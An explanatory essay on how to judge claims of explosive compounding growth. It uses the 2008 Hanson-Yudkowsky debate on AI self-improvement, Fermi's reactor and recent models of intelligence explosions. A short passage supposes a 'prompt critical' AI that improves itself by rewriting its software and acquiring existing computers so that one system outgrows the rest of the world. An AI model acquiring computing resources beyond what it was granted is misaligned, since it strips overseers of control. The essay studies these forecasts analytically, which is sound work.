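# Hockey-stick projections and compounding feedback loops: how to judge claims that a small gain will trigger an explosion

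## The claim and the 2008 dispute over it

A hockey-stick projection is a forecast of slow growth that suddenly turns steeply upward. Startups made the shape notorious during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, with business plans that showed a few lean years and then unlimited market growth. The same shape appears in forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do.

The bend usually comes from a feedback loop, in which a process's output becomes an input to the same process. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses bonds as a simple example. A man earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the $500 each year, his income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds. This creates a feedback loop, and his holding grows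 by 4% a year because each year's interest enlarges the sum that earns interest the next year.

The word "explosion" covers at least three different outcomes here, and they are easy to confuse. Sometimes it means only that the quantity ends up far above where it started, by whatever path, as when the man inherits ten million dollars. Sometimes it means steady exponential growth, by the same percentage every year. The reinvestor's $100,000 becomes about $148,000 after ten years and about $5 million after a hundred, and a chart of it looks like a hockey stick even though the growth rate stays at 4%. In the most demanding sense, the growth rate itself rises from year to year. For that, the reinvestor would need something like a bank that raised his interest rate whenever his balance doubled.

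### Stall or run away

In late 2008 Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book. They called the event "foom", and Yudkowsky used the word to mean that a single system would jump, within weeks or hours, to a level far above anything else around.

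His post "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December argued from history. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, and brains improved at a steady or mildly accelerating pace. Human brains, which hardly changed over the last ten thousand years, then produced knowledge and technology that grew exponentially or a little faster. In both cases the source of the improvement stayed about the same while its product got better. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would be different, he argued, because it would be improving the same algorithms it used to make the improvements.

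Yudkowsky described this as a change of equation. If y is the progress so far and t is time, ordinary progress follows y = F(t), so it depends on time. When the output feeds back into the improver, the equation becomes dy/dt = F(y), so the speed of progress depends on the progress so far. In the simplest case, where F is a straight line, this is the change from spending bond interest to reinvesting it.

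Yudkowsky was clear that folding does not guarantee an explosion. A compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stalled. But he doubted that a self-improving AI would progress at a pace people could follow, because its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought an extremely narrow "keyhole". In the comments under his *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he drew an analogy with temperature. Most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for us, so it is fairly safe to predict that an unknown place is unlivable. Likewise, he expected an AI to improve either so slowly that it looked stuck or so fast that it went "foom".

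One reader asked at the time how Yudkowsky could call the keyhole narrow when he had just said that no mathematics would predict the trajectory. He answered that estimating the size of the window an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth is a different problem from predicting its path. That seems a fair answer to the question, but a later comment on *Hard Takeoff* raises a stronger objection. That commenter pointed out that m in the reinvestment equation dy/dt = m·y can take any value, and that nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast, so the useful thing would be to estimate m. This is right for plain exponential growth. The keyhole looks narrow only if folding tends to produce a growth rate that rises or dies away, and whether it does depends on F, which nobody had measured.

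### The firm with a 0.1% chance of billions

Hanson replied on 4 December with "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". He quoted a 2005 magazine guide for founders, which warned that hockey-stick estimates would only undermine a plan's credibility, and then imagined a firm defending one anyway. The firm has studied many models of demand for its product, and in nearly all of them demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow models and make billions in the fast ones. The firm concludes that the venture is a great investment even if there is only a 0.1% chance that the true model is a fast one.

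The arithmetic is correct. If the prize is $2 billion, a 0.1% chance of winning it is worth $2 million on average, against a stake of $1 million. But the conclusion depends on the 0.1%. If the real chance is one in a million, it is worth only $2,000, and the investor should keep the money.

The firm also has no grounds for its 0.1%. The share of possible models that grow fast is not a probability, because it depends on how one writes the models down, so 0.1% isn't a modest figure just because many of the models are fast. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the models are all those with constant growth and a doubling time between 1 year and 1,000 years. If they are spread evenly by growth rate, about 95% of them grow faster than the interest rate. That share falls to about 1% if the same models are spread evenly by doubling time, even though no fact about customers has changed.

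Hanson wanted a record of outcomes instead of the count. Very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Nations and species also have complicated dynamics, and few of them grow a thousandfold or accelerate for long. When pressed, he claimed only that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens says little", not that explosions never happen.

The parody isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who used the history of brains and technology to argue which equations apply, rather than just counting them. He also never claimed that most AIs would take off. He replied that the vast majority would not, but that some companies do get their hockey stick, so there can be no universal law of diminishing returns that would have prevented Microsoft or Google. But this reply concedes that "stall or run away" is only a claim about the middle of the range, between those two outcomes.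 It would still hold if 999 in 1,000 self-improving systems stalled, so an investor can't use it to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Hanson had two further objections. First, loops in which one kind of growth helps another are common in growth theory. More people means more inventors, for example. Cheaper transport lets producers serve larger regions, which supports a more specialised economy, including more specialised transport, which makes transport cheaper again. Economies contain many such loops and mostly do not grow explosively. Second, new ventures usually have a coherent story about why their growth will accelerate, so having one is weak evidence that it will.

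Hanson had already offered a historical example in November. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. By 1968 his team had the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing working, and it seemed better placed than any other group to improve its way past the rest of the world. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, as well as the few big insights that one team can have early.

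### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky replied that these examples had the wrong kind of feedback loop. Engelbart's tools made his engineers only slightly faster at making further tools, so the gains compounded slowly. Cheaper transport did not change the design of the human brain. He also argued that much of what slows human economies, such as poor incentives, unwieldy organisations and regulation, comes from having many people with conflicting aims, and he saw no reason for it to apply to a single mind.

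*Sustained Strong Recursion*, which followed within days, has the sharpest version. Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a loop is strong by pushing on the output and seeing whether the speed of the process changes. His example was Moore's Law, which he took as a doubling of computing power every eighteen months. Chip engineers already use computers, so this could be a strong loop. He imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen.

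Next he supposed that the engineers, and the whole economy around them, were software running on the chips they made. Let y be the time that passes for the engineers and t be calendar time. If computing speed grows as e^y, and the engineers run at the speed of their computers, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches the date C. This is a finite-time singularity, and it indicates where the model must fail, since infinite computation is physically impossible. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine because everyone now thinks twice as fast, the next takes four and a half, and the total never passes thirty-six months. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would multiply the growth rate by 64, which makes this a strong loop by his own test.

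He said that none of this was going to happen. He meant the scenario to show that engineers *running* on computers differ from engineers *using* them, and on that narrow point he was surely right. How much it tells us about real research is less clear. The best evidence in the exchange came from a long reply to *Sustained Strong Recursion* by Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering. Jed thought the guess about seventeen months was wrong. He said that more computing power speeds up chip design a lot, roughly in proportion, because designers depend on simulation. With computers from ten years ahead, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. But developing the manufacturing process requires physical experiments, and many of those would go no faster.

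Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he hadn't known this. But the correction doesn't obviously help Yudkowsky's case. If Jed was right, the chip industry already had a strong feedback loop, and it produced a fairly steady doubling time. Jed explained that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, and the complexity used up the extra computing power. So a strong loop can produce plain exponential growth when the problems get harder about as fast as the tools get better.

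Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "recursive." Hanson observed in the same thread that it could mean growth that accelerates, which leaves open whether any given AI would be recursive, or a circle of factors that help one another, which leaves open whether the circle accelerates. Yudkowsky said he meant neither. He meant rewriting y = F(t) as dy/dt = F(y), and he granted that a system rewritten this way "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat. Calling a system recursive in his sense therefore doesn't establish how fast it will improve.

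### What was left to find out

Hanson continued the argument in a 2010 post, where he imagined a "city-ularity" in which someone discovers the deep theory of cities, builds a perfect one and uses the proceeds to conquer the world. He wrote that nobody fears this because cities need many details to work well, and no single insight supplies them. He thought minds were similar. "The Betterness Explosion" (2011) extended the parody to a theory of how to make anything better.

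Hanson states his case most briefly in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage, which likens the scenario to a comic-book villain's plot and gives fifteen reasons for doubt in one long sentence. The reasons include that in sixty years of AI research the high-level design of systems had mattered only modestly for performance, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson was attacking the idea of a *local* explosion, in which one small team and its AI outgrow the rest of the world in days to months. He had said in 2008 that he did expect sudden jumps in growth, but only worldwide ones.

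By 2013 the debate was closer to having a shared question. In *New report*, which announced a technical paper on the subject, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by putting its improvements to work on itself. He and Hanson had disagreed about this in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought the fourfold difference came nowhere near showing that, and added that people in any field pick the easy improvements first.

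Nobody could measure those returns in 2008, because no AI was doing AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes loops that are much less fanciful than engineers living inside their chips. In one, AI systems improve the algorithms behind the next AI systems. In another, they do the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. For loops like these, one can ask how much progress each round adds to the next, and how long a round takes once it has to wait for experiments and factories. Even if a loop is fast, its gains could stay with one developer or spread to its rivals. Hanson's demand for a record of how many similar forecasts came true also still applies, and an investor could have made the same demand of the dot-com founders.

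## When a loop sustains itself and when it speeds up

Nobody in the 2008 dispute measured how fast a process improves as a function of how far it has already come. Two numbers capture most of what matters about that function. Loop gain determines whether a process keeps growing after the outside push ends. The returns exponent determines whether its percentage growth rate rises each year. People often confuse the two, but evidence that a loop sustains itself doesn't show that it will speed up. The man who reinvested his bond interest had a loop that could run forever, but its growth rate stayed at 4%.

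### Loop gain

Suppose an advertising campaign brings a magazine 100 new subscribers, who each pay once. The magazine spends the money on five extra articles. Each article attracts 40 people to a free trial, and a quarter of them subscribe, so the first 100 subscribers bring in another 50. The loop gain is the further gain that one unit of gain produces after one trip round the loop, which is 0.5 in this example.

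Those 50 bring 25 more, the 25 bring 12 or 13, and the campaign brings in about 200 subscribers in total. For any gain g below 1, the total is 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) times the original push, which is 2 times at a gain of 0.5 and 10 times at 0.9. Even with a tenfold return, the growth would fade out, and the magazine would need another campaign to restart it.

At a gain of 1.1, the sum has no limit. With no further input, one unit becomes 1.1 units after one trip around the loop, 1.21 after two, and about 117 after 50. Each trip still adds only 10%, so if every trip takes the same time, this is ordinary exponential growth.

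A loop's gain is the product of the gains of its links. Each of the magazine's subscribers pays for 0.05 articles, each article attracts 40 trial readers, and each trial reader has a one-in-four chance of subscribing, so the gain is 0.05 × 40 × 0.25 = 0.5. A long loop can have a low gain even if each link loses little. If three links each pass on 80% of what reaches them, the gain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and the total effect is only about twice the initial push. One weak link can also bring the gain below 1 when the other two are strong, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.9. A founder who proves that customers love the product and that sales bring in money still has to show that the money buys improvements customers will notice.

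How long a gain lasts also matters, because whatever remains of the original unit counts towards the return. After a year, a dollar in the reinvestor's bonds has become the original dollar plus four cents of reinvested interest, so its loop gain is 1.04 a year. If the bonds lost 5% of their value every year, the loop gain would be 0.99 and the holding would shrink. Lasting assets can therefore sustain growth on small returns, while a product whose advantage wears off within a year has to earn back its whole cost in that year.

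### The Chicago reactor

In 1942 Enrico Fermi and his collaborators in Chicago watched a loop gain rise past 1 in a large pile of graphite bricks and uranium lumps. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons. Some of these split further atoms, and the rest escape from the pile or are absorbed by other material. The loop gain, which physicists call the multiplication factor, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Each extra layer of bricks raised it, because a neutron in a bigger pile is more likely to hit uranium before it escapes.

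Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the pile always had a small, steady source to amplify. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how the team left indium foil near the centre every night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at 15 layers to 470 at 36 layers and 12,400 at 54. If the material had only just replaced the neutrons it used up, the pile's greater size would have raised the reading about sevenfold between 15 and 54 layers. It rose almost 300-fold, and multiplication accounts for the remaining factor of about 40. The factor for the pile as a whole, g, stayed below 1 throughout, so these readings trace the 1/(1 − g) curve as g approaches 1.

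They also let Fermi predict the threshold. As amplification grows without limit, its inverse falls to zero. He plotted an inverse measure against the number of layers and found that the curve would reach zero at about the 56th. Well before that point, the team put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They stopped building at layer 57.

On 2 December, Fermi's team drew the last cadmium rod out in steps. At each step the neutron level climbed and then settled at a new height, as it should when the gain is below 1. In Yudkowsky's retelling (*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013), Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted: "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off."

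With all the cadmium out, the multiplication factor was only about 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,155 trips to double. Most of them are prompt neutrons, which appear at the moment of fission and complete a trip in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. According to Fermi's report, it doubled about once a minute (Yudkowsky gives two minutes).

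The difference came from delayed neutrons, the roughly 0.6% that fission fragments release when they break down some time after the fission itself. Without them the factor was 0.9946, so the prompt neutrons could amplify the reaction but not sustain it, and each round of growth had to wait for the delayed ones. This slowed the doubling several hundredfold and made the pile easy to run by hand. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the intensity took about four hours to double when the rod was one centimetre beyond the critical position.

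How fast a loop grows depends as much on its gain as on its cycle time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. When a loop has a fast path and a slow path, its pace depends mostly on whether the fast path has a gain above 1 by itself.

Yudkowsky applied this distinction to AI but insisted he was not arguing by analogy. If returns on reinvested thinking are well below 1, he suggested, even millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than a single one would. If returns are slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he tentatively attributed to Hanson. In his third scenario, an AI is "prompt critical" and can improve itself by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. This scenario helps identify which parts of a loop have to wait for something slow. But Fermi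 had measured his materials and knew how neutrons behave, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a mind.

### The returns exponent

Even a prompt-critical reactor doubles at a steady rate while its multiplication factor stays the same. For the growth rate itself to rise, the speed of improvement has to increase more than in proportion to the level already reached. The usual way to write this is

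dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the level, k is a constant and r is the returns exponent. In economists' terms r is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If A is 1% higher, improvement is about r% faster. At r = 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays where it was. At r = 2, doubling the level makes improvement four times as fast.

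The solution for r = 1 is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For any other r it is

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt.

When r is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows roughly as a power of time, as t² for r = 0.5 and as t⁵ for r = 0.8. This growth never stops, but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. When r is above 1, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date. The power on the left is then negative, so A becomes infinite on that date. This is the finite-time singularity in Yudkowsky's example of engineers living on chips.

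The difference is easier to see in doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table gives the results when the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

| Returns exponent r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 272 months | 898 months |
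| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | equally long | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 2 | half as long | 17 hours | 24 months |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings finish within 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. At r = 0.8, the loop sustains itself but doesn't speed up. It takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold and then keeps growing, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

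An exponent above 1 does not require each new idea to be easier than the last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces how recent models of AI research arrive at one. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

Here A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. But if the researchers are themselves software, and A measures how efficiently that software uses its computers, then research labour is A times the available computing power. The exponent on A rises to 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever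 λ is larger than β.

Papers define r differently. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point as Ord's r but otherwise differs from it. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.5.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research that looks like loop gain but is a test of the returns exponent. It is the strength of the feedback, after losses, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the number describes whether a percentage lead grows or fades. A 1% lead in neutrons stays at 1% in a reactor with a multiplication factor of 1.1, whereas a 1% lead in capability widens when Burtsev's reproduction number is 1.1, which means that the growth rate is rising. Saying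 that this reproduction number is above 1 is therefore a much stronger claim than saying the same of a reactor's multiplication factor. If the feedback and the rate at which progress gets harder are constant and there is no delay, Burtsev's equation becomes the power law above, with r above 1 exactly when the reproduction number is above 1.

Burtsev also points out that fast progress is weak evidence for a reproduction number above 1, because money and computing power can produce fast progress without it. Feedback can also matter a good deal when the number stays below 1. In one such scenario, which uses illustrative numbers, it cuts the time to an arbitrary threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Several laboratories can also exceed 1 together when none would alone. If each of two laboratories has a number of 0.7 by itself and gets another 0.4 from its rival's advances, their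 combined number is 1.1.

The scale used to measure A can also change the answer. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, as defined by the odds of winning. Ord notes that the same history of chess programs is therefore roughly linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating has to say on which scale. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But it can still be an effect of the chosen measure. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable on some date, its average time between failures goes to infinity, while its success rate only reaches 100%.

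### Why cycle time matters

The power law treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In a real loop, each cycle takes time. In Ord's example, a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are short enough that people hear a smooth howl. When the loop consists of designing and training a new AI system, a step may last months.

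Suppose A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years. A then reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the gains instead take effect only once a year, each year adds A² to A. A is then 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six years, about 10.7 trillion. It never reaches infinity, and replacing A² with a faster-growing function would not change that. By any given date, the loop has run a finite number of times and added a finite amount each time, so A is still finite. The same holds if the cycle time varies but never falls below some minimum, however short.

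A falling doubling time does not mean that the cycle time is falling. In the sixth year of the example, A doubles every 17 days on average, and its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, while the cycle time remains one year. Ord stresses the difference because doubling time depends on both how much each trip around the loop adds and how long the trip takes.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with equations in which every improvement takes effect after a delay. Any fixed delay prevents a singularity in their models, though growth that would have reached one without the delay is still enormous. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, at a rate that doubles if the delay is halved. Burtsev similarly finds that spending more on research makes a lead widen faster only up to a point, after which the delay limits how fast it can widen. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a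 delay of half a year, a lead takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however large the budget.

A singularity requires the cycle time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition: a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of successive cycles (T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on) add up to a finite total while the gains in A add up without limit. If the times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many cycles by any date. If the gains add up to a finite amount, A has a ceiling, however many cycles the loop completes.

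A model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. In it, AI systems do all the work of doubling computer speeds, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as with Yudkowsky's engineers. This corresponds to r = 2. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, and by then computing speed has doubled infinitely many times. Ord's objection to continuous equations doesn't apply to this model because its cycles shrink. But a real chip factory may not be able to shrink its cycles this way, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the cycle time of any such loop gets arbitrarily close to zero.

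A loop that easily meets one condition for a singularity but narrowly misses the other won't have one. Ord compares two artificial loops. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the cycle times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years) add up without limit. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does have a singularity, because its cycle times add up to about 101 years while its gains add up without limit.

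This example also shows that knowing whether a loop has a singularity may be of little practical use. For the whole first century, the loop without one would be much more alarming than the loop with one. The theorem is hard to dispute because it is only a statement about sums, but people can dispute whether AI research has a shortest possible cycle and how short it is. A minimum of a year would change the forecast a great deal, while with a minimum of an hour, the growth might be indistinguishable from an explosion over any period people care about.

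### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity, a possibility that the power law excludes. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date. Starting from 2 and measuring time in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

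To see why, consider how long A takes to get from its present level to infinity. If dA/dt = f(A), each small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the total is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

There is a singularity when this total is finite and f stays positive as A grows. The total is finite for f(A) = A^1.001. It is infinite for A log A, and even for the faster-growing A log A log log A.

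Ord suggests that A log A could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that in the continuous setting this is a narrow range of cases, which any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would easily upset. The range is much wider if cycles have a minimum length. Every case in which the gain per trip rises more than in proportion to A then gives growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, an outcome he calls the default.

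As Ord warns, this is not very reassuring. If AI only made research run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get ten years of progress every year. Knowing that A stays finite does not help people who are worried about that speed.

### What a stretch of data can show

Suppose A's growth rate is 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the power law, A would be heading for a singularity. But Ord points out that if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²) and never becomes infinite. A run of rising growth rates is consistent with both outcomes, whether it lasts three months or thirty.

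More data of the same kind can't settle the question, because the integral above runs over every level from the current one to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels that the process has already reached. A loop might behave as if r = 1.2 while A grows a thousandfold and as if r = 0.8 ever after. Or it might grow slowly for decades and then speed up. Cycle times have the same problem. In Ord's pair of artificial loops, the first million cycles take 14.4 years when the nth lasts 1/n of a year, and 13.5 years when it lasts 1/n^1.01. Only the second loop can reach a singularity, but after a million cycles an observer would have seen little to separate the two.

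Ord advises treating a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how much further the cycle time can drop. This seems right, and it means relying much less on fitting curves and more on asking engineers which steps could go faster.

Detecting acceleration over a limited stretch is easier, and Li and colleagues calculate how much data it takes. In their model, improvements arrive at random intervals, and either the pace is steady or each improvement makes the next arrive slightly sooner. If every improvement raises the pace by 1%, then by their formula it takes about 69 improvements to tell the two cases apart with a 5% chance of error, by which time the pace has almost doubled. If the effect is 0.1%, it takes about 320. These figures assume an observer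 who sees every improvement as it arrives and already knows the starting pace and the size of the effect to look for. Real observers see published papers and product releases, and they have to guess the starting pace, the size of the effect, and any improvements they didn't see.

### Close to the line

Loops are hardest to judge when the gain is near 1, because small errors in the estimate matter most there. A loop gain of 0.9 multiplies a push by 10, a gain of 0.95 by 20 and a gain of 0.99 by 100, while at 1.01 the total grows without limit. An estimate of 0.95, give or take 0.05, therefore covers everything from a tenfold boost to growth that never ends. Early data barely help, because ten trips after a push of one unit, the running total is 10.5 units with a gain of 0.99 and 11.6 with a gain of 1.01. Fermi saw this in the pile, where the intensity took a long time to level off just below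 the critical point and rose slowly just above it.

Unlike most forecasters, he could also test his materials before building with them. Even so, he concluded that the tests had underestimated the materials' multiplication factors by about 0.003 or 0.004. That error is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1. The pile reached the critical point before the team had completed the planned sphere.

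The forecast date is just as sensitive to the returns exponent, r. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the singularity arrives after about 8 years at r = 1.2, 15 years at r = 1.1 and 145 years at r = 1.01. At r = 1 it never arrives. An estimate of 1.1 ± 0.1 is therefore compatible with a singularity in eight years or none at all. Averaging over the possible values of r doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that if r could lie right next to the threshold of 1, the expected waiting time is infinite, even assuming the explosion is certain to come, because it takes so long when r is barely above 1.

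Over a shorter period, though, it hardly matters whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. If the first doubling takes the same time in both cases, a process with r = 1.01 grows a thousandfold in 116 months and one with r = 0.99 does so in 124. For someone planning for the next ten years, it matters much more whether r is closer to 0.8 or to 1.2.

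## How compounding growth ends

A returns exponent describes how a loop behaves under present conditions, but growth changes those conditions. A company runs out of new customers for its product. When one step of a process speeds up, the slower steps limit the overall speed. Researchers use up the easy discoveries. Cycles that have been getting shorter reach a minimum length.

### Ceilings

The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation,

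dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is tiny. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). Growth has therefore slowed by only 1% when y is a hundredth of the ceiling, by 10% at a tenth, and by half at the midpoint. Up to the midpoint the curve steepens, and after it the curve flattens into the top of an S. This slowing near a ceiling is saturation.

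Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and the number would double every year if there were no limit. One analyst thinks the market holds a million people, and another thinks it holds 100 million. The first expects 19,802 users after a year and the second 19,998. That difference is too small for any company to detect in its sales figures. After ten years, though, the first analyst expects about 912,000 users and the second about 9.3 million.

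Real data can be even less helpful, because growth may not slow as evenly as the logistic equation assumes. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begins to slow. Below the halfway point, even infinitely many perfect measurements contain no information about the ceiling. Similarly, the first buyers of a new technology are usually enthusiasts, and if everyone else behaves differently, you can't tell from early sales where sales will stop.

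The more of an S-curve the data cover, the more accurately a fit can estimate its ceiling. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports on some 35,000 curves that Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker fitted to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95%. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to US oil from traditional extraction and puts the error at ±2.8%, but the data there cover 85% of the curve, so little is left to forecast.

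The 20% figure is hard to use because a forecaster has to know that the data cover half the curve, which requires knowing roughly where the ceiling is. The forecaster can't get this from the fit, because fitted curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, as Modis himself warns. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and a fit with that bias will put the present near the midpoint wherever it really is on the curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of the field, mentions the stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint.

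The record of such forecasts is poor. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak as production has risen. Even Modis, who corrects for the bias by favouring the fit with the highest ceiling, forecast a number of American Nobel laureates that was 18% too low ten years later. The error was within his stated margin, and he called it bad luck.

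Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows unusually early. Outside evidence about the ceiling helps more than a better curve fit. For example, a disease can't infect more people than the population contains, and an analyst who knows the size of a market doesn't have to infer it from the bend in a curve.

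### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input that does not grow with the rest and so limits the whole. It's easier than a ceiling to calculate in advance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a process that needs two algorithms whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts and A is the efficiency of the whole, then

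1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

When both parts have an efficiency of 1, 1/A is 2 and A is 0.5. Making the second part ten times as efficient lowers 1/A to 1.1 and raises A to 0.91, only 1.8 times its old value. Even if the second part needed no resources, the first would need as much as before, so improving the second part alone can never more than double A. The elasticity also falls, because a 1% improvement in the second part raises A by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.09% after the tenfold improvement.

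The same arithmetic works for unequal parts. If the improving part accounts for a share s of the total cost, the whole can improve by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). The limit is tenfold for a part that makes up 90% of the cost and a hundredfold for one that makes up 99%.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI research much more than others, and so to produce "growth spurts". Suppose one part improves by 5% a year while another doubles every year. The whole grows by 38% in the first year, about 9% in the fifth and barely more than 5% in the tenth. Someone who tracked only the part that doubles would see no slowdown. A part can also have a low ceiling. If the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations already run at 50% efficiency, their efficiency can at most double.

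In Jed's account of chipmaking, physical experiments were the slow part. But the formula assumes that both parts are necessary and that nobody finds a way around the slow one. That is often false over longer periods, because engineers notice what is slowing them down and work on it. If they make both parts ten times as efficient, the whole process also becomes ten times as efficient. A bottleneck therefore affects the speed of growth more than its final level. In the long run, the whole process improves about as fast as the necessary part that improves most slowly.

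### Rising difficulty

Growth can also slow because each further gain takes more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this by treating growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, meaning the growth each one produces. If the number of researchers rises tenfold and growth stays the same, research productivity must have fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

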